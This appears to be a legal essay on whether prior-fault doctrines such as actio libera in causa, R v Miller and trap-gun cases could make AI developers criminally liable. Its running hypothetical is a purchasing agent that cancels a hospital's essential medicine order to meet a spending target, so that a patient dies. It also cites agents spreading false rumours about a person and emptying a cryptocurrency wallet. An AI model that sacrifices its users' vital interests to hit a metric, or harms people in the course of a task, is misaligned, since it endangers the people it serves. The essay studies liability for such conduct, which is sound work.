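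Dimock also criticizes substituted fault, arguing that the intoxication rules in the common law and in Canada violate several principles of criminal justice and that appeals to prior fault cannot justify them. In the Brenton case, for example, Brenton's decision to share a marijuana cigarette had little in common with the fault required for assault. Tiffany (2025) rejects any transfer of culpability from one time to another. If that is right, courts would have to abandon substituted fault entirely, however foreseeable the harm was. They could still punish the person for whatever was blameworthy about the earlier act at the time.

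### Plans that include their own excuse

The argument for counting an earlier wrong against a later act is stronger when the person planned both. In *Contrived Defenses and Deterrent Threats*, Finkelstein and Katz (2008) discuss people who arrange to commit a crime under conditions that would normally justify or excuse it. One of their examples is a man who starts a forest fire so that he can burn someone else's property as a firebreak. Once the fire is spreading, burning the property is the right thing to do, but it is also a step in a wicked plan. Finkelstein and Katz are inclined to judge each step by the character of the whole plan, so the man would lose his defence.

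They support this with an opposite case. A householder may not normally kill to protect a television set, but it may be permissible to threaten to do so, because an effective threat prevents the theft without violence. They argue that if the whole plan of threatening and following through is acceptable, carrying out the threat may be too. They add that the interest at stake must be important enough to justify the whole plan.

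Christopher (2011), in *Permissible Parts in Impermissible Wholes & Impermissible Parts in Permissible Wholes*, objects that one act can belong to both kinds of plan. Suppose a householder warns a thief, "I will kill you if you steal my property." The householder knows the warning will probably deter the thief, but hopes it will provoke an attack and create a chance to kill in self-defence. The thief steals, then attacks, and the householder kills him. The killing is permissible as the execution of a legitimate threat, but impermissible as the last step in a contrived defence. Christopher accepts that such cases are unusual and that the link between the two problems may hold in the vast majority of other cases.

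A more basic limitation is that the argument doesn't apply to a careless developer. It depends on a wicked plan that can make its parts wicked too, and a company that releases an agent after poor testing has no plan for the agent to hurt anyone.

### Treating the earlier act as the crime

Robinson would not blame the man for the later act. The man who started the forest fire keeps his defence for burning the firebreak, because everyone is better off if he burns it. If the law withdrew the defence, the landowner could lawfully stop him while the town burned. A volunteer helping him burn the same field would also be acting lawfully, while he would not.

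The schemer is instead guilty because, by starting the forest fire, he caused the burning of the firebreak, and he intended that burning when he started the fire. Robinson's draft statute makes this a general rule. A person who causes the conditions of a defence is guilty of the eventual offence if they had the required state of mind when they caused those conditions. A parallel provision covers people who were too drunk to have that state of mind at the time of the offence.

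Robinson's approach ties the degree of guilt to the person's actual fault. He imagines a husband who knows that he beats his wife uncontrollably after drinking with his friends. One evening the husband decides to kill her, and he drinks heavily to bring on the beating. If he is then too drunk to know what he is doing, he is guilty only of reckless homicide under the Model Penal Code. Robinson would convict him of murder. Another husband kills his wife while drunk but had no idea that drink might make him violent. The Code also treats him as reckless, but Robinson would convict him of negligent homicide at most, and of no homicide if a reasonable person would not have seen the danger. Fain, the sleeper who shot the hotel porter, could have been guilty of reckless homicide for going to sleep in a public room with a pistol.

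In *Causing the Conditions of One's Defense*, Alexander (2011) thinks that the supposed puzzle disappears once a court judges each moment separately. A person can be blameless at the time of the harm and culpable earlier, and neither judgement affects the other. In one of his examples, Molly wants to kill her cabin mate on a ship but cannot bring herself to do the stabbing. Instead, she stands across the cabin, holding a knife with the blade pointing outwards, and waits for a large wave to throw her at her victim. While in the air she is only an object, but she is still an intentional killer because of what she did before the wave struck.

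Alexander says that the Code comes "close to right", which is surprising after Robinson's criticisms. He says this partly because his examples concern epilepsy, threats, emergencies and self-defence. None of them depends on the accused's own drunkenness, for which the Code treats people as reckless even though they may never have been.

### Objections to moving the crime back in time

Some crimes are hard to locate in an earlier choice. Finkelstein and Katz imagine a burglar who has himself shot from a cannon through the window of a jewellery shop. Burglary means entering a building, and he isn't entering one when he climbs into the cannon. By the time he enters, he has no control over his movements. Germany's Federal Court of Justice recognised the same limit for drunk driving in 1996. The philosopher Michael Moore replies that taking something just means causing it to move, and that other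 crimes can be understood in the same way. Finkelstein and Katz answer that this strains the language, since causing a burglary is not the same as burgling. They seem right about how judges should read existing statutes. A legislature could remove the difficulty by adopting a rule like Robinson's, which expressly covers people who cause themselves to do what the law forbids.

Homicide avoids that problem, but the earlier act must be a close enough cause of the death. Finkelstein and Katz point out that drinking does not necessarily cause a killing in the legal sense, even if the killing would not have happened without it. Robinson expects courts would often find the earlier act too remote unless a statute provided otherwise.

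Christopher raises a different problem, about self-defence. A man points a fake gun at a woman so that she will draw a real one, and then shoots her with his own real gun. Robinson does not discuss such a case, but if the man can still claim self-defence, his shot is lawful and he is guilty only because of the earlier trick. A bystander who knows about the trick and has to choose between them would then have to side with the murderer. Christopher thinks Robinson's approach works for firebreaks but not for this case.

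Alexander's treatment of a similar case suggests an answer. When the attacker is an innocent person whom the schemer has duped, Alexander holds that the schemer's self-defence can at best be excused, never justified. He also thinks third parties should side with whoever is less culpable, which here means the woman. Christopher's case therefore shows that a court has to be careful about which later acts it calls lawful, but not that it should look for guilt anywhere other than in the trick.

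Christopher also questions why the law should punish people who arrange a defence but not people who arrange to avoid an element of the crime. Someone who gives an enemy a plane ticket, knowing that one flight in 500,000 crashes and hoping that this one will, is probably not guilty of homicide if the enemy dies in a crash. The line between elements and defences depends partly on how a statute happens to be worded. California defines murder as an "unlawful" killing, which can make the absence of self-defence look like an element, while in other places self-defence is purely a defence. The same scheme to kill in self-defence might therefore be murder in one state and no crime in another.

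This is a strong objection to rules that work only by taking defences away. It has less force against Robinson's approach, because he always looks for an earlier act that caused the harm and was done with the required state of mind. The person who gave the ticket probably escapes liability for the ordinary reason that the gift was not the legal cause of the crash. The point matters for developers because they usually have no defence for a court to take away, and the prosecutor's difficulty is that an element of the crime is missing on the day of the harm.

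Another possible objection is that a conviction should not rest on an act that was lawful in itself. Robinson replies that whether an act is lawful often depends on the state of mind behind it. Carrying tools is legal, but carrying them on the way to a burglary can amount to an attempt. This reply is convincing when someone intends harm, but less so for negligence, because many lawful acts carry some risk that a jury could later call unreasonable. The Code provides some protection by requiring a gross deviation from reasonable care, and a developer would rely heavily on that requirement.

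The most serious difficulty is proving what the accused was thinking at the time of the earlier choice. Jurors normally infer a state of mind from the act in front of them, so if a man aims a gun and fires, they can conclude he meant to hit something. They can infer very little from a fourth beer about what the drinker expected to happen at midnight. Robinson considered making the accused disprove the earlier fault, but he thought US Supreme Court decisions of the 1970s probably forbade this, because they require the state to prove every element of an offence beyond reasonable doubt. He concluded that American law was left with rules that were "either unjust or unworkable". Companies may be easier to investigate than drinkers, since their staff often write down their concerns before a release.

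### Punishing the creation of risk

A legislature can avoid most of these difficulties by punishing the dangerous act itself, as with drunk driving. In the 1980s it was also an offence in Alaska to carry a gun while drunk, and in Michigan to hunt while drunk. The prosecutor need not prove what the accused foresaw about any particular victim, and the conviction does not describe the accused as a killer or an attacker.

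Alexander's views partly support this position. He holds that Decina was culpable as soon as he drove with knowledge of the risk, whether or not he had a seizure, and that the results of a culpable act don't affect how much a person is to blame. If so, the deaths of the four children added nothing to what Decina deserved. Most legal systems, however, punish causing a death more severely than risking one, and victims' families would generally expect them to.

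Robinson objects that such offences are too blunt to use alone. Someone who gets drunk in order to kill commits the same offence of dangerous intoxication as someone who gets drunk carelessly, and the penalty cannot properly reflect the difference. The penalty is also the same whether the eventual harm was a broken window or a death, unless the legislature makes the sentence depend on the harm. The cap on sentences for the German offence does this to a limited extent.

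Mixed versions are possible. The English scholars J. C. Smith and Glanville Williams proposed a crime of dangerous intoxication for people who escaped conviction for another offence because they were drunk. The Criminal Law Revision Committee rejected it in 1980, partly because juries already had enough questions to decide. Robinson sketched a version in which the accused could escape by proving that they had not been at fault about the harm when they got drunk. This would help the prosecutor, but he doubted that juries would understand such a technical offence.

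### What a prosecutor would have to prove in the hospital case

With substituted fault, the prosecutor in the hospital case would begin with the day the patient died. Majewski had thrown punches, so the court only had to supply a state of mind. The developer's staff did nothing to the patient that day, so there would be no act to which the court could attach a substituted state of mind. The prosecutor would first have to persuade the court that the agent's cancellation of the order was the developer's act, which existing intoxication rules do not establish.

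If the court accepted that, the prosecutor would need to show only some sufficiently blameworthy conduct before the release, such as cutting short the tests, and not that anyone had foreseen a death or should have. Staff could then be guilty of homicide when their only proven fault was poor testing. In the case of the cigarette, Robinson criticises the same leap from general fault to a specific crime.

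If the release itself is the crime, the prosecutor must identify the people who decided on it and show that it caused the death despite what the hospital did afterwards. The prosecutor must also prove that, when those people made the decision, they were at fault with regard to somebody's death. Robinson's example of the camper van with the faulty muffler shows why the last point matters. The driver might be negligent about the muffler, about sparks, about a forest fire, or about a fire that threatens a town, and statutes that refer only to "fault" in causing the emergency do not specify which of these matters.

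The developer's staff could likewise have been at fault about several things:

- They ran too few tests before the release.
- They knew that the agent sometimes dropped useful orders to meet a numerical target.
- They knew, or should have known, that customers might use it to order supplies on which lives depend.
- They knew, or should have known, of a substantial risk that somebody would die.

Only the last of these is enough for homicide, although the others may be evidence of it. Tests in which the agent forgot to order printer paper would probably prove neither recklessness nor negligence about a death. But managers could be reckless if they read an engineer's written warning that hospitals were likely to use the agent and that a dropped order could kill a patient, then released the agent without doing anything about it.

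An offence of creating risk would have to be in force before the release. Suppose the legislature had made it a crime to release a purchasing agent without testing whether it cancels essential orders to meet a spending target. The prosecutor would prove the release, the missing test and whatever fault the statute required for omitting the test. Neither the hospital's decisions nor the patient's death would matter. The prosecutor could have brought the charge a week after the release, before anyone was harmed. Under a statute modelled on the German offence, the prosecutor would also have to wait until the agent did serious harm, but would not have to show that anyone could have expected it.

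### The approach that holds up best

Treating the earlier act as the crime holds up best against the objections. The guilty act and the guilty mind coincide, so the court doesn't have to pretend that anyone had a state of mind they lacked. Tiffany's objection doesn't apply, because no blame moves from one time to another. Unlike substituted fault, this approach also distinguishes a company that knowingly risked people's lives from one that was careless about testing.

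The drawback is that some blameworthy people will be acquitted of the serious charge. A developer may have behaved badly before a release without being at fault for anyone's death, and a prosecutor who suspects worse may be unable to prove it. Prosecutors will still mostly be unable to charge developers with crimes defined by a particular act, such as entering a building, unless the legislature rewrites those crimes.

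An offence of creating risk can fill part of this gap. It seems better suited to companies than to drinkers, because a statute can require a specific test or safeguard and an inspector can check whether the company carried it out. But legislators would have to know in advance which safeguards matter. If nobody had thought of testing purchasing agents against spending targets before the hospital's patient died, the developer could have complied with every existing rule.

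## Testing the comparison between a drunk offender and an AI developer

Nobody seems to have applied *actio libera in causa* to AI developers, at least not in English, German or Spanish. Scholars who write about earlier fault mostly discuss drink, drugs and illness, while those who write about crime and AI mostly discuss negligence and unsafe products. An argument for applying the doctrine to developers therefore has to draw on both literatures, and it can be no stronger than the comparison between a drunk offender and an AI developer.

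A man who gets drunk and injures somebody compares with the developer in the hospital case as follows:

| Feature | Drunk offender | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier choice | Drinks freely while sober | Releases the agent freely |
| Knowledge at that time | Drink can make people lose control | Agents can do things that nobody planned |
| State of mind at the harm | Not the one the crime requires | Not the one the crime requires |
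| Who does the harm | The same person | The agent, working for the hospital |
| Value of the earlier choice | Mostly private pleasure | Possibly large, and for many people |
| How long the danger lasts | Hours | Years |

### What the two cases share

The two cases are closely alike in how control is lost. Each glass weakens the drinker's control over himself, and releasing the model's weights ended the developer's control over the agent. The comparison would be weaker if the developer had kept the model on its own servers.

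The drunk offender and the AI developer also have the same kind of knowledge. A drinker knows that drunk people do stupid and violent things, but not which of them he will do tonight. Gless and colleagues describe the makers and users of self-teaching robots in much the same way, and Gless and Wohlers (2019) later discussed manufacturers' duties under the heading "foreseeable unforeseeability".

Legal systems disagree about how much a drinker can be blamed on the basis of such general knowledge. For AI, *Criminal Liability in Offenses Involving Autonomous Systems Driven by Artificial Intelligence* (Kızılırmak, 2025) argues that programmers and manufacturers should be able to foresee, in general terms, the harms typical of their kind of system. A self-driving car's manufacturer should foresee collisions, but without special knowledge it could not foresee the car's software malfunctioning and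 hacking into a bank. By this standard, wrongly cancelling an order is a typical failure for a purchasing agent. Whether a patient's death is also typical depends on whether the developer should have expected hospitals to use the agent.

On the day of the harm, neither the drunk man nor the developer's staff have the guilty mind that the crime requires. The drunk man may be too drunk to form one, while the staff, though sober, have never heard of the patient.

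### One person or two

Majewski threw the punches himself, and he was the same person drunk as he had been sober. In the hospital case, the agent cancelled the order, and the agent is separate from the developer.

Melissaris (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, criminal acts, criminal responsibility*, argues that a machine does not act in the sense that matters to criminal law. To act in this sense, a person must consciously control their movements and be able to picture what they are doing in its wider setting. Suppose a mortgage lender's computer predicts that a borrower, Betty, will default, because a glitch has recorded her as unemployed. An analyst, Adam, emails the result to his manager. Adam can understand that the message concerns a real woman and may affect her future, while the computer is not aware that Betty exists or that anyone will read its prediction.

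Melissaris concludes that the machine's actions cannot relieve the programmer of responsibility for the harm, as a human wrongdoer's might. Responsibility "rolls back" to the programmers or users, although their inability to see inside the machine may still matter because it affects how remote the harm was and how grave a risk they took. Agents have improved since 2023, and an agent can now describe in detail who would suffer if it cancelled an order. That weakens the claim that machines have no picture of their surroundings. But the argument rests mainly on the claim that machines are not conscious, and a detailed description does not prove that an agent is conscious.

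Even if Melissaris is right, the argument only removes a possible obstacle between the release and the harm, and the release is still the developer's only act. This mismatch defeats the comparison with *Majewski*, because the English rule adds a state of mind to something the accused did, but it does not defeat the comparison with the approach that treats the earlier act as the crime. Under that approach, it matters less whether the drinker causes the harm with his own fists or through something else he set going, and the German "tool theory" already treats him almost as two people.

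The separation between developer and agent may even justify a stricter standard, because a developer can run the same model through thousands of simulated orders before releasing it. A drinker cannot test his own drunken behaviour on that scale before deciding whether it is safe to go to the pub.

### Social value and socially accepted risk

Courts rarely need to weigh the benefits of a night's drinking, because the pleasure goes mostly to the drinker and society loses little by holding people responsible for the consequences. A useful AI model, by contrast, may save many people time and money, and some models may save lives. A rule that treated every release as reckless in itself, as English law treats heavy drinking, would condemn developers who had done nothing wrong.

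Gless and colleagues tried to solve this problem for programmers' negligence. They start from the German rule that a person is negligent if they caused a harm they could have foreseen and did not take the care needed to prevent it. When applied to robots that learn, the rule seems to make either nobody liable, because the machine acted on its own, or the maker liable for everything, because some harm is always foreseeable.

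One argument against the idea that nobody is liable compares a robot's maker to a zoo manager who lets a tiger out of its cage. If the tiger kills people in the street, the manager cannot plead that tigers are wild and nobody can control them, because that is why the manager should have kept the cage shut. Likewise, a robot's unpredictability gives its maker a reason to take care.

To avoid the opposite extreme, Gless and colleagues would limit how much care the law demands. They argue that if manufacturers risked punishment however careful they were, robots would soon disappear from the market, along with their benefits. Self-driving cars, for example, might reduce the number of deaths on German roads, which reached 3,377 in 2014 and were mostly due to human failure. The law could therefore require manufacturers to use the best knowledge and technology available when they build, program,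 test and monitor their robots. If a robot still does something unexpected and hurts somebody, that person is the victim of "a socially accepted risk" and not of anyone's negligence. The standard would be stricter for robots with less social value, such as toys.

Gless and colleagues also considered whether robots might become part of the normal risks of life. Under German doctrine, if you persuade a friend to walk in a forest and a tree falls on him, you are not responsible for his death, even if you were hoping for it. They thought the robots of 2016 were still too unusual to count as this sort of risk, but that self-driving cars might one day be ordinary enough. Familiarity seems a poor test for the hospital case, because patients rarely know what software orders their medicine, and it is hard to see how they could have accepted its risks.

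Other German scholars have since disagreed about the underlying concept of permitted risk (*erlaubtes Risiko*). Mitsch (2018), in *Probleme der Kollisionsfälle beim autonomen Fahren*, thinks it correctly explains why autonomous driving is lawful, but notes that quite a few writers object. Mitsch also asks why a programmer is not guilty of attempted homicide for writing software for cars, knowing that some of them may collide. The question is less far-fetched in Germany than in England because German law defines intent more broadly. Without some concept of permitted risk, it would be hard to explain why ordinary engineers are not guilty of attempted homicide.

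Kızılırmak also rejects liability for every harm that is foreseeable in general terms, because that would make life impossible. But Kızılırmak acknowledges that nobody has yet worked out comprehensive rules of conduct for AI, and that proper care remains vague in matters such as choosing training data and evaluating safety. A court would therefore have to find out from experts, case by case, what the standard of "the best knowledge and technology available" requires.

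*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) expects developers to defend themselves by citing industry standards, voluntary ethics guides and professional advice, and by arguing that even large risks are small beside the benefits of AI. It objects that the last argument assumes developers can predict the benefits accurately, while their lawyers say that nobody could have predicted the harm. A court should be suspicious of a company that makes both claims about the same product.

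A simpler reply to the argument from benefits is that an AI system's usefulness can justify the risk that remains after sensible precautions, but not the decision to skip them. A purchasing agent, for example, is just as useful to its customers if the developer first spends a week testing it against spending targets. The difference in social value between drinking and developing AI therefore changes the fault required, but does not defeat the comparison. Some courts treat the choice to drink as enough fault, whereas a prosecutor should have to identify a precaution that a careful company would have taken and the developer did not.

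### Hours of drink and years of use

Alcohol wears off by the next day or so, but a downloaded model remains usable. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), Jordi Weinstock, who teaches at Harvard Law School, compares agents that people "set and forget" to stray dogs. These agents were given a task at some point and are still running, although nobody directs them anymore.

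Because a model stays in use for a long time, it is harder to prove that its developer was at fault when releasing it. A man on his third pint can foresee the rest of his evening fairly well, but the developer in the hospital case would have had to foresee an ordering system that nobody had built yet.

But running an agent for years in many copies also increases the total risk. Suppose that 5,000 hospitals install the agent, and that each has a one in 10,000 chance per year of a fatal cancelled order. Over four years, the chance of at least one death across all the hospitals is about 86 per cent. Because the developer makes one decision for all of them, a risk that looks trivial to each hospital may be substantial for the developer. Whether it is also unjustified depends on what the hospitals gain from the agent.

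Manufacturers also learn more about their products as time passes. Gless and colleagues write that German law requires manufacturers to keep monitoring customer reports and to react immediately to news of accidents. Manufacturers may have to warn people, recall the product or stop selling it. Managers who fail to do this can be guilty of causing injury or death by omission, even if it was legal to put the product on the market. Gless has called this a "dormant duty to act", which takes effect when reports of harm arrive. American law is less demanding. More than thirty states recognise some duty after a sale, such as a duty to warn, but courts have repeatedly refused to make manufacturers update their products.

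A drunk man has no such second chance, because the drink that makes him dangerous also stops him from noticing. The developer in the hospital case could have published a warning, even though it could not have recalled its agent. If three other hospitals had reported cancelled medicines in the first year, a German prosecutor might do better to charge the staff who ignored those reports than the staff who approved the release. The difference in duration does not invalidate the comparison, but it means the developer may also be at fault for what it did or failed to do after the release.

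### The nearest argument in print

Kızılırmak comes closest to applying prior fault to people who build AI, using a German rule on negligent undertaking (*Übernahmeverschulden*). To decide whether somebody was negligent, German courts generally ask whether the conduct fell below the standard of a careful person and whether this particular person could have met that standard. Someone who lacked the necessary skill might therefore avoid a finding of negligence. Under the rule on negligent undertaking, that person is still at fault for deciding to take on a dangerous task without the ability it required.

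Kızılırmak gives the example of a driver who uses a driving assistance system without understanding it. The system gives a warning, the driver does not take over, and the car crashes. Perhaps the driver could not have reacted properly at that moment, but nobody had forced them to use a system they had not learned to operate.

Applied to developers, the rule would in effect forbid people from building complex and risky AI systems without enough competence. If they did so anyway and the system was involved in a crime, they could not plead their own incompetence. Kızılırmak expects this to matter little to large companies and more to projects like Random Darknet Shopper, a program two artists used to buy goods, including illegal drugs, on the internet's black markets. Even there the rule might not apply, because hardly anyone had experience with such programs at the time.

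The same reasoning applies to the unskilled programmer as to the drunk offender. Being incapable later doesn't excuse someone who was at fault earlier. However, the drinker causes his own incapacity, whereas the programmer lacked the skill all along and should have noticed. The rule also doesn't cover a skilled team that releases an agent too early.

A prosecutor could argue that a company takes on a task beyond its abilities whenever it releases an agent that it cannot test for hospital use. Kızılırmak does not go that far, with good reason. No developer can test a general-purpose agent for every use, so the argument would make nearly all of them negligent, which permitted risk is supposed to prevent.

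### Acting through an innocent agent

Other comparisons may fit a developer better than the drunk offender does. One is with a person who commits a crime through somebody who is not to blame. If a man hands a nurse a syringe of poison and tells her it contains vitamins, he is guilty of murder if the injection kills the patient. The nurse is an "innocent agent", and the law treats her act as his.

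*Inteligencia artificial como «actuante» en el derecho penal. Una primera aproximación* favours a similar rule for people who use AI to commit crimes. It proposes a new category of "actants" for AI devices, between the subjects and the objects of criminal law. Melissaris thinks that courts could treat machines as innocent agents but finds the result awkward, since the law would then recognise a whole class of actors who could never be guilty of anything. Gless and colleagues add no new category and treat a programmer who knowingly makes a robot hurt someone as having committed the crime with a tool, however intelligent the robot is.

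This comparison is weakest on the state of mind it requires. The man with the syringe knows what is in it, but the developer did not know what its agent would do. Innocent agency therefore covers a developer who plans a crime, just as *actio libera in causa* covers a man who drinks to get up the courage to kill, but it does not cover a careless developer.

### Setting a trap gun

In *People v. Ceballos* (1974), a Californian who believed that thieves had tried to break into his garage mounted a pistol inside, aimed at the doors and wired to fire when one of them opened. While he was out, an unarmed 16-year-old boy opened a door, and the pistol shot him in the face. A jury convicted Ceballos of assault with a deadly weapon.

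The Supreme Court of California upheld the conviction. Ceballos argued that he could lawfully have shot the boy if he had been at home, but the judges would not extend that reasoning to a trap. They said that a person on the spot may realise there is no need to shoot, whereas deadly mechanical devices are "without mercy or discretion". They added that this burglary would not have justified shooting even if Ceballos had been at home.

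The decision rules out several defences a developer might raise. Ceballos was not there, did not know who would open the door, and made no further decision before the gun went off, but none of this excused him because he had set the trap.

But a trap gun does only what the person who sets it wants it to do. Ceballos aimed the pistol and chose what would fire it. In the hospital case, the hospital made the connection and set the cost target, and the fatal cancellation was a failure of the agent rather than its purpose. The point about discretion is also weaker for an agent, since an engineer can build one that checks with a pharmacist before it cancels a medicine.

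The comparison is stronger when the developer knows more precisely what triggers the harm. Suppose tests had shown that the agent always cancels the most expensive order when a monthly target is at risk. If the company released it for general use without disclosing this, that would be closer to leaving a loaded gun behind the door, although the company still wouldn't have wanted to hurt anyone.

### Keeping a dangerous animal

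Unlike a trap gun, an animal does things its keeper neither chose nor wanted, and in this respect it is much more like an AI agent. Weinstock and two colleagues at Harvard, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, base their "canine agentic framework" on this likeness. According to Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, they took the idea from medieval English law, which had different rules for ordinary dogs, dangerous dogs, foxes and wolves.

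They sort AI systems into four classes by how dangerous each system is and whether a person or organisation can answer for it. The examples come from Farrar's article and Weinstock's interview with the Harvard Gazette.

| Class | Danger | Accountable owner | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | Low | Yes | New York City's chatbot, which told business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips |
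| Pit bull | High | Yes | A system that helps to rank patients in an emergency room |
| Fox | Low | No | An agent that spread false rumours about a person who had rejected its code |
| Wolf | High | No | An agent that empties somebody's cryptocurrency wallet and has no clear owner |

Weinstock compares AI agents to dogs, foxes and wolves. The owner of a Pomeranian has to correct its mistakes and compensate anyone it harms. Pit bulls need closer regulation, but the victim still knows whom to sue. People largely tolerate foxes. Wolves are the hard case because a court may have nobody to hold responsible. Weinstock expects some agents to end up beneath thousands of layers of other agents, with no traceable link to a human. He would like to extend the rules for owned dogs to foxes and wolves, for example by having a bank's website refuse any agent that lacks the equivalent of a collar naming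 its owner.

The agent in the hospital case fits two of Farrar's classes. In the hospital's hands it is a pit bull, dangerous but with an obvious owner. From the developer's side it resembles a fox, the class in which Farrar puts models that thousands of people have copied and modified. The scheme is good at identifying who controls the agent today, but the developer gave up control eighteen months ago. Farrar does say that the creator of a fox could still be liable for sharing a malicious model on purpose or for extreme carelessness. Extreme carelessness is close to the *Model Penal Code*'s requirement of a gross deviation.

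Another weakness is that the scheme is mainly about compensation. Weinstock works on tort law, the part of civil law that deals with injuries. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* notes that injuries from software usually lead to civil claims for negligence, not criminal charges. Civil law can also make a manufacturer pay when it was not at fault. Universität Würzburg's *Infobrief Strafrechtliche Produkthaftung*, an information letter on criminal liability for products, rules out any equivalent in criminal law, where the prosecutor has to find individuals who are personally to blame.

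That claim does not always hold outside Germany. Under England's Dangerous Dogs Act 1991, the owner of a dog that is dangerously out of control can commit an offence even if nobody can show that the owner was careless. A legislature could pass a similar law for AI agents, but it would most naturally apply to the hospital that kept the agent rather than the company that trained it.

An older rule in English and American civil law is more useful for judging the developer. The keeper of a tiger had to pay for any injury it caused, but the keeper of a dog had to pay only if they already knew the dog was vicious. An AI purchasing agent is more like a dog than a tiger, because most copies will never seriously hurt anyone. A developer who had seen it drop useful orders in testing to meet a numerical target would be like a keeper whose dog had already bitten someone. Those test results would not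 be enough for a homicide charge, but the inquiry would be much like the one in *Decina*, which depended on what the driver already knew about his seizures.

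## Finding the decision that carries the fault

A prosecutor who treats the earlier act as the crime has to identify that act. Developers make hundreds of decisions about a model, and those about the purchasing agent in the hospital case would stretch over two years or more. Different people make these decisions, and those who make the later ones usually know more. Listing the decisions by date makes it easier to choose among them.

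### Building the timeline

It is easiest to start with the harm and work backwards, noting each point at which somebody at the developer contributed to it or could have prevented it. Each entry needs a date, the names of the people who decided, what they knew about a danger to life, and what else they could have done. (What they should have foreseen on each date is harder to prove and raises questions of its own.)

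The evidence for an entry should date from the time of the decision or earlier. If an engineer writes a memo after the patient's death saying that the danger was always obvious, the memo is weak evidence of what anyone thought at the time of release.

| Decision | Fault it could show | Records that could prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Training goal and data | Usually negligence at most, for example in rewarding low spending without penalising missed orders | Reward specifications, notes on datasets, messages about rejected alternatives |
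| Testing | Negligence in leaving out an obvious test, or recklessness in ignoring a dangerous result | Test plans and results, requests for more time |
| Release | Recklessness, if the people who approved it knew of an unjustified risk to life | Risk assessments, minutes, signatures, written objections |
| Safeguards | Negligence or recklessness in omitting a cheap protection, such as asking a person before cancelling an order | Design proposals, cost estimates, reasons for refusing them |
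| Permitted uses | Negligence or recklessness in inviting uses that nobody had tested | Licence terms, advertising, letters to customers |
| Updates | Negligence in changing the agent without testing it again | Version history, test results for each version |
| Monitoring | Negligence in not looking for failures | Usage logs, alert settings, staffing plans |
| Response to warnings | Recklessness in understanding a danger and leaving it alone | Complaints, incident reports, replies and their dates |

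Developers often choose the safeguards and permitted uses before a release and revise them afterwards, so these may need several entries.

The release should be listed as a separate decision even when it follows directly from training. CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) that OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model because of safety concerns. A company that can hold back a finished model can hardly argue that it had no choice about releasing one. If the company has a written standard for release, the prosecutor can compare that standard with the test results the managers saw.

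Later entries may have better records than earlier ones. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) points out that developers can design agents to log their own activity in detail. European law also now produces dated evidence of what some manufacturers knew. Since 11 September 2026, companies selling digital products in the EU have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product, or that a severe incident has affected its security. A fuller notification must follow within 72 hours, according to *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (The Brussels Times, 2026). But these duties concern security, so a hospital's complaint about a cancelled medicine would probably not trigger them.

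### Going back too far

Almost any decision looks suspicious to someone who knows that a patient died. The patient would have lived if the developer had not trained the agent, and also if its founders had never started the company. A prosecutor who treats every contributing decision as a possible crime will end up accusing people of doing ordinary work.

For example, the engineers rewarded the agent during training for keeping within a budget. That was a sensible goal for an agent that would buy printer paper, and it is part of what made the agent useful. The decision to reward it is a possible crime only if a careful engineer, knowing what those engineers knew that day, would have chosen differently because of a risk to somebody's life. Otherwise, the prosecutor should rule it out as a crime but may keep it as evidence, because people who had rewarded thrift had a good reason to test, before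 the release, what the agent would give up to save money.

In *Are Programmers in or out of Control?*, which discusses self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, Bo (2024) proposes another limit, that programmers should be responsible only for risks their own job requires them to prevent. If a badly designed dashboard leaves a driver unable to take over, for instance, that is arguably not the programmer's fault. In the hospital case, an engineer who built the spending reward would not be to blame for what the sales staff told hospitals.

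Bo also assumes that programmers can't yet be expected to foresee many failures caused by flawed data, although they may one day know enough to owe a duty of care. That assumption fits a programmer who receives labelled data from another firm, but it is less convincing for a developer that selects and filters its own data.

### Stopping too early

Whether the release was the developer's last decision depends on how the developer supplied the model. The release is a convenient endpoint because it has a date and a signature. Ending the timeline there also helps the defence, since the developer may have known less about the agent on that day than at any time afterwards.

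A hosted model runs on the developer's own computers, and customers reach it over the internet. The developer can retrain it, block certain actions, close an account or withdraw the model. Each day it leaves the model unchanged, it could have acted differently. A developer that has published the weights cannot do any of this to copies that other people have downloaded, but it can still issue warnings, post a corrected version and close its own download page.

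For any date after the release, the prosecutor should ask whether the developer could still have affected the copy that did the harm, and whether anyone there knew or should have known of the danger. If the answer to either question is no, that date is a poor basis for a charge.

Bo argues that programmers' control starts in development and "continues into the use phase". Programmers of autonomous weapons may have to update a system or change its targeting settings before or even during an operation, and can then consider the risks of a specific attack. But Bo also describes control as continuing when the effects of earlier programming appear on the battlefield, which is control in a much weaker sense. Someone who posts poisoned chocolates determines what happens to the person who eats them, but cannot stop it once the parcel has gone. Similarly, a developer's earlier choices still shape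 what a downloaded model does, but the developer can no longer stop it. Those choices may matter for causation, but the timeline should not show them as new decisions.

### The duty to deal with a danger one has created

Even if the developer could have stepped in, failing to do so is a crime only if the law required it to act. English law has a rule on this, which comes from a case about a burning mattress.

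The defendant in *R v Miller* (1983) was squatting in a house and fell asleep with a lit cigarette. He woke to find his mattress smouldering, moved to the next room and went back to sleep. The house caught fire. He told the police he had nothing to put the fire out with, so he just left it. A jury convicted him of arson, and he received six months in prison.

Miller's lawyers argued, reasonably, that he was asleep when he set the mattress alight, so that act was neither voluntary nor reckless, and that by the time he was reckless he was no longer doing anything. *A Comment on R. v. Miller* (Ziff, 1984) describes two ways around the problem. A court could treat everything from lighting the cigarette to leaving the room as one continuing act, much as the judges in *Fagan* treated the pressure of the car's wheel. Or it could say that Miller had a duty to act once he noticed the fire, and that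 his failure to do so was the guilty act.

The House of Lords upheld the conviction and preferred the second explanation, mainly because juries would find it easier to follow. Lord Diplock saw no reason why criminal liability should not extend to failing to take steps within one's power against "a danger that one has oneself created". It made no difference that Miller had started the fire by accident. He became responsible when he realised what was happening, provided he could still do something about it. Calling the fire brigade would have been enough. Ziff notes that the rule requires the person to take reasonable steps, not to prevent all damage.

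Miller's earlier act was innocent, and his guilty mind came later, at the same time as his failure to act. This order is the reverse of that in *Majewski*, and it helps the prosecutor. A developer whose release was entirely reasonable could therefore still commit a crime by ignoring what it learned afterwards.

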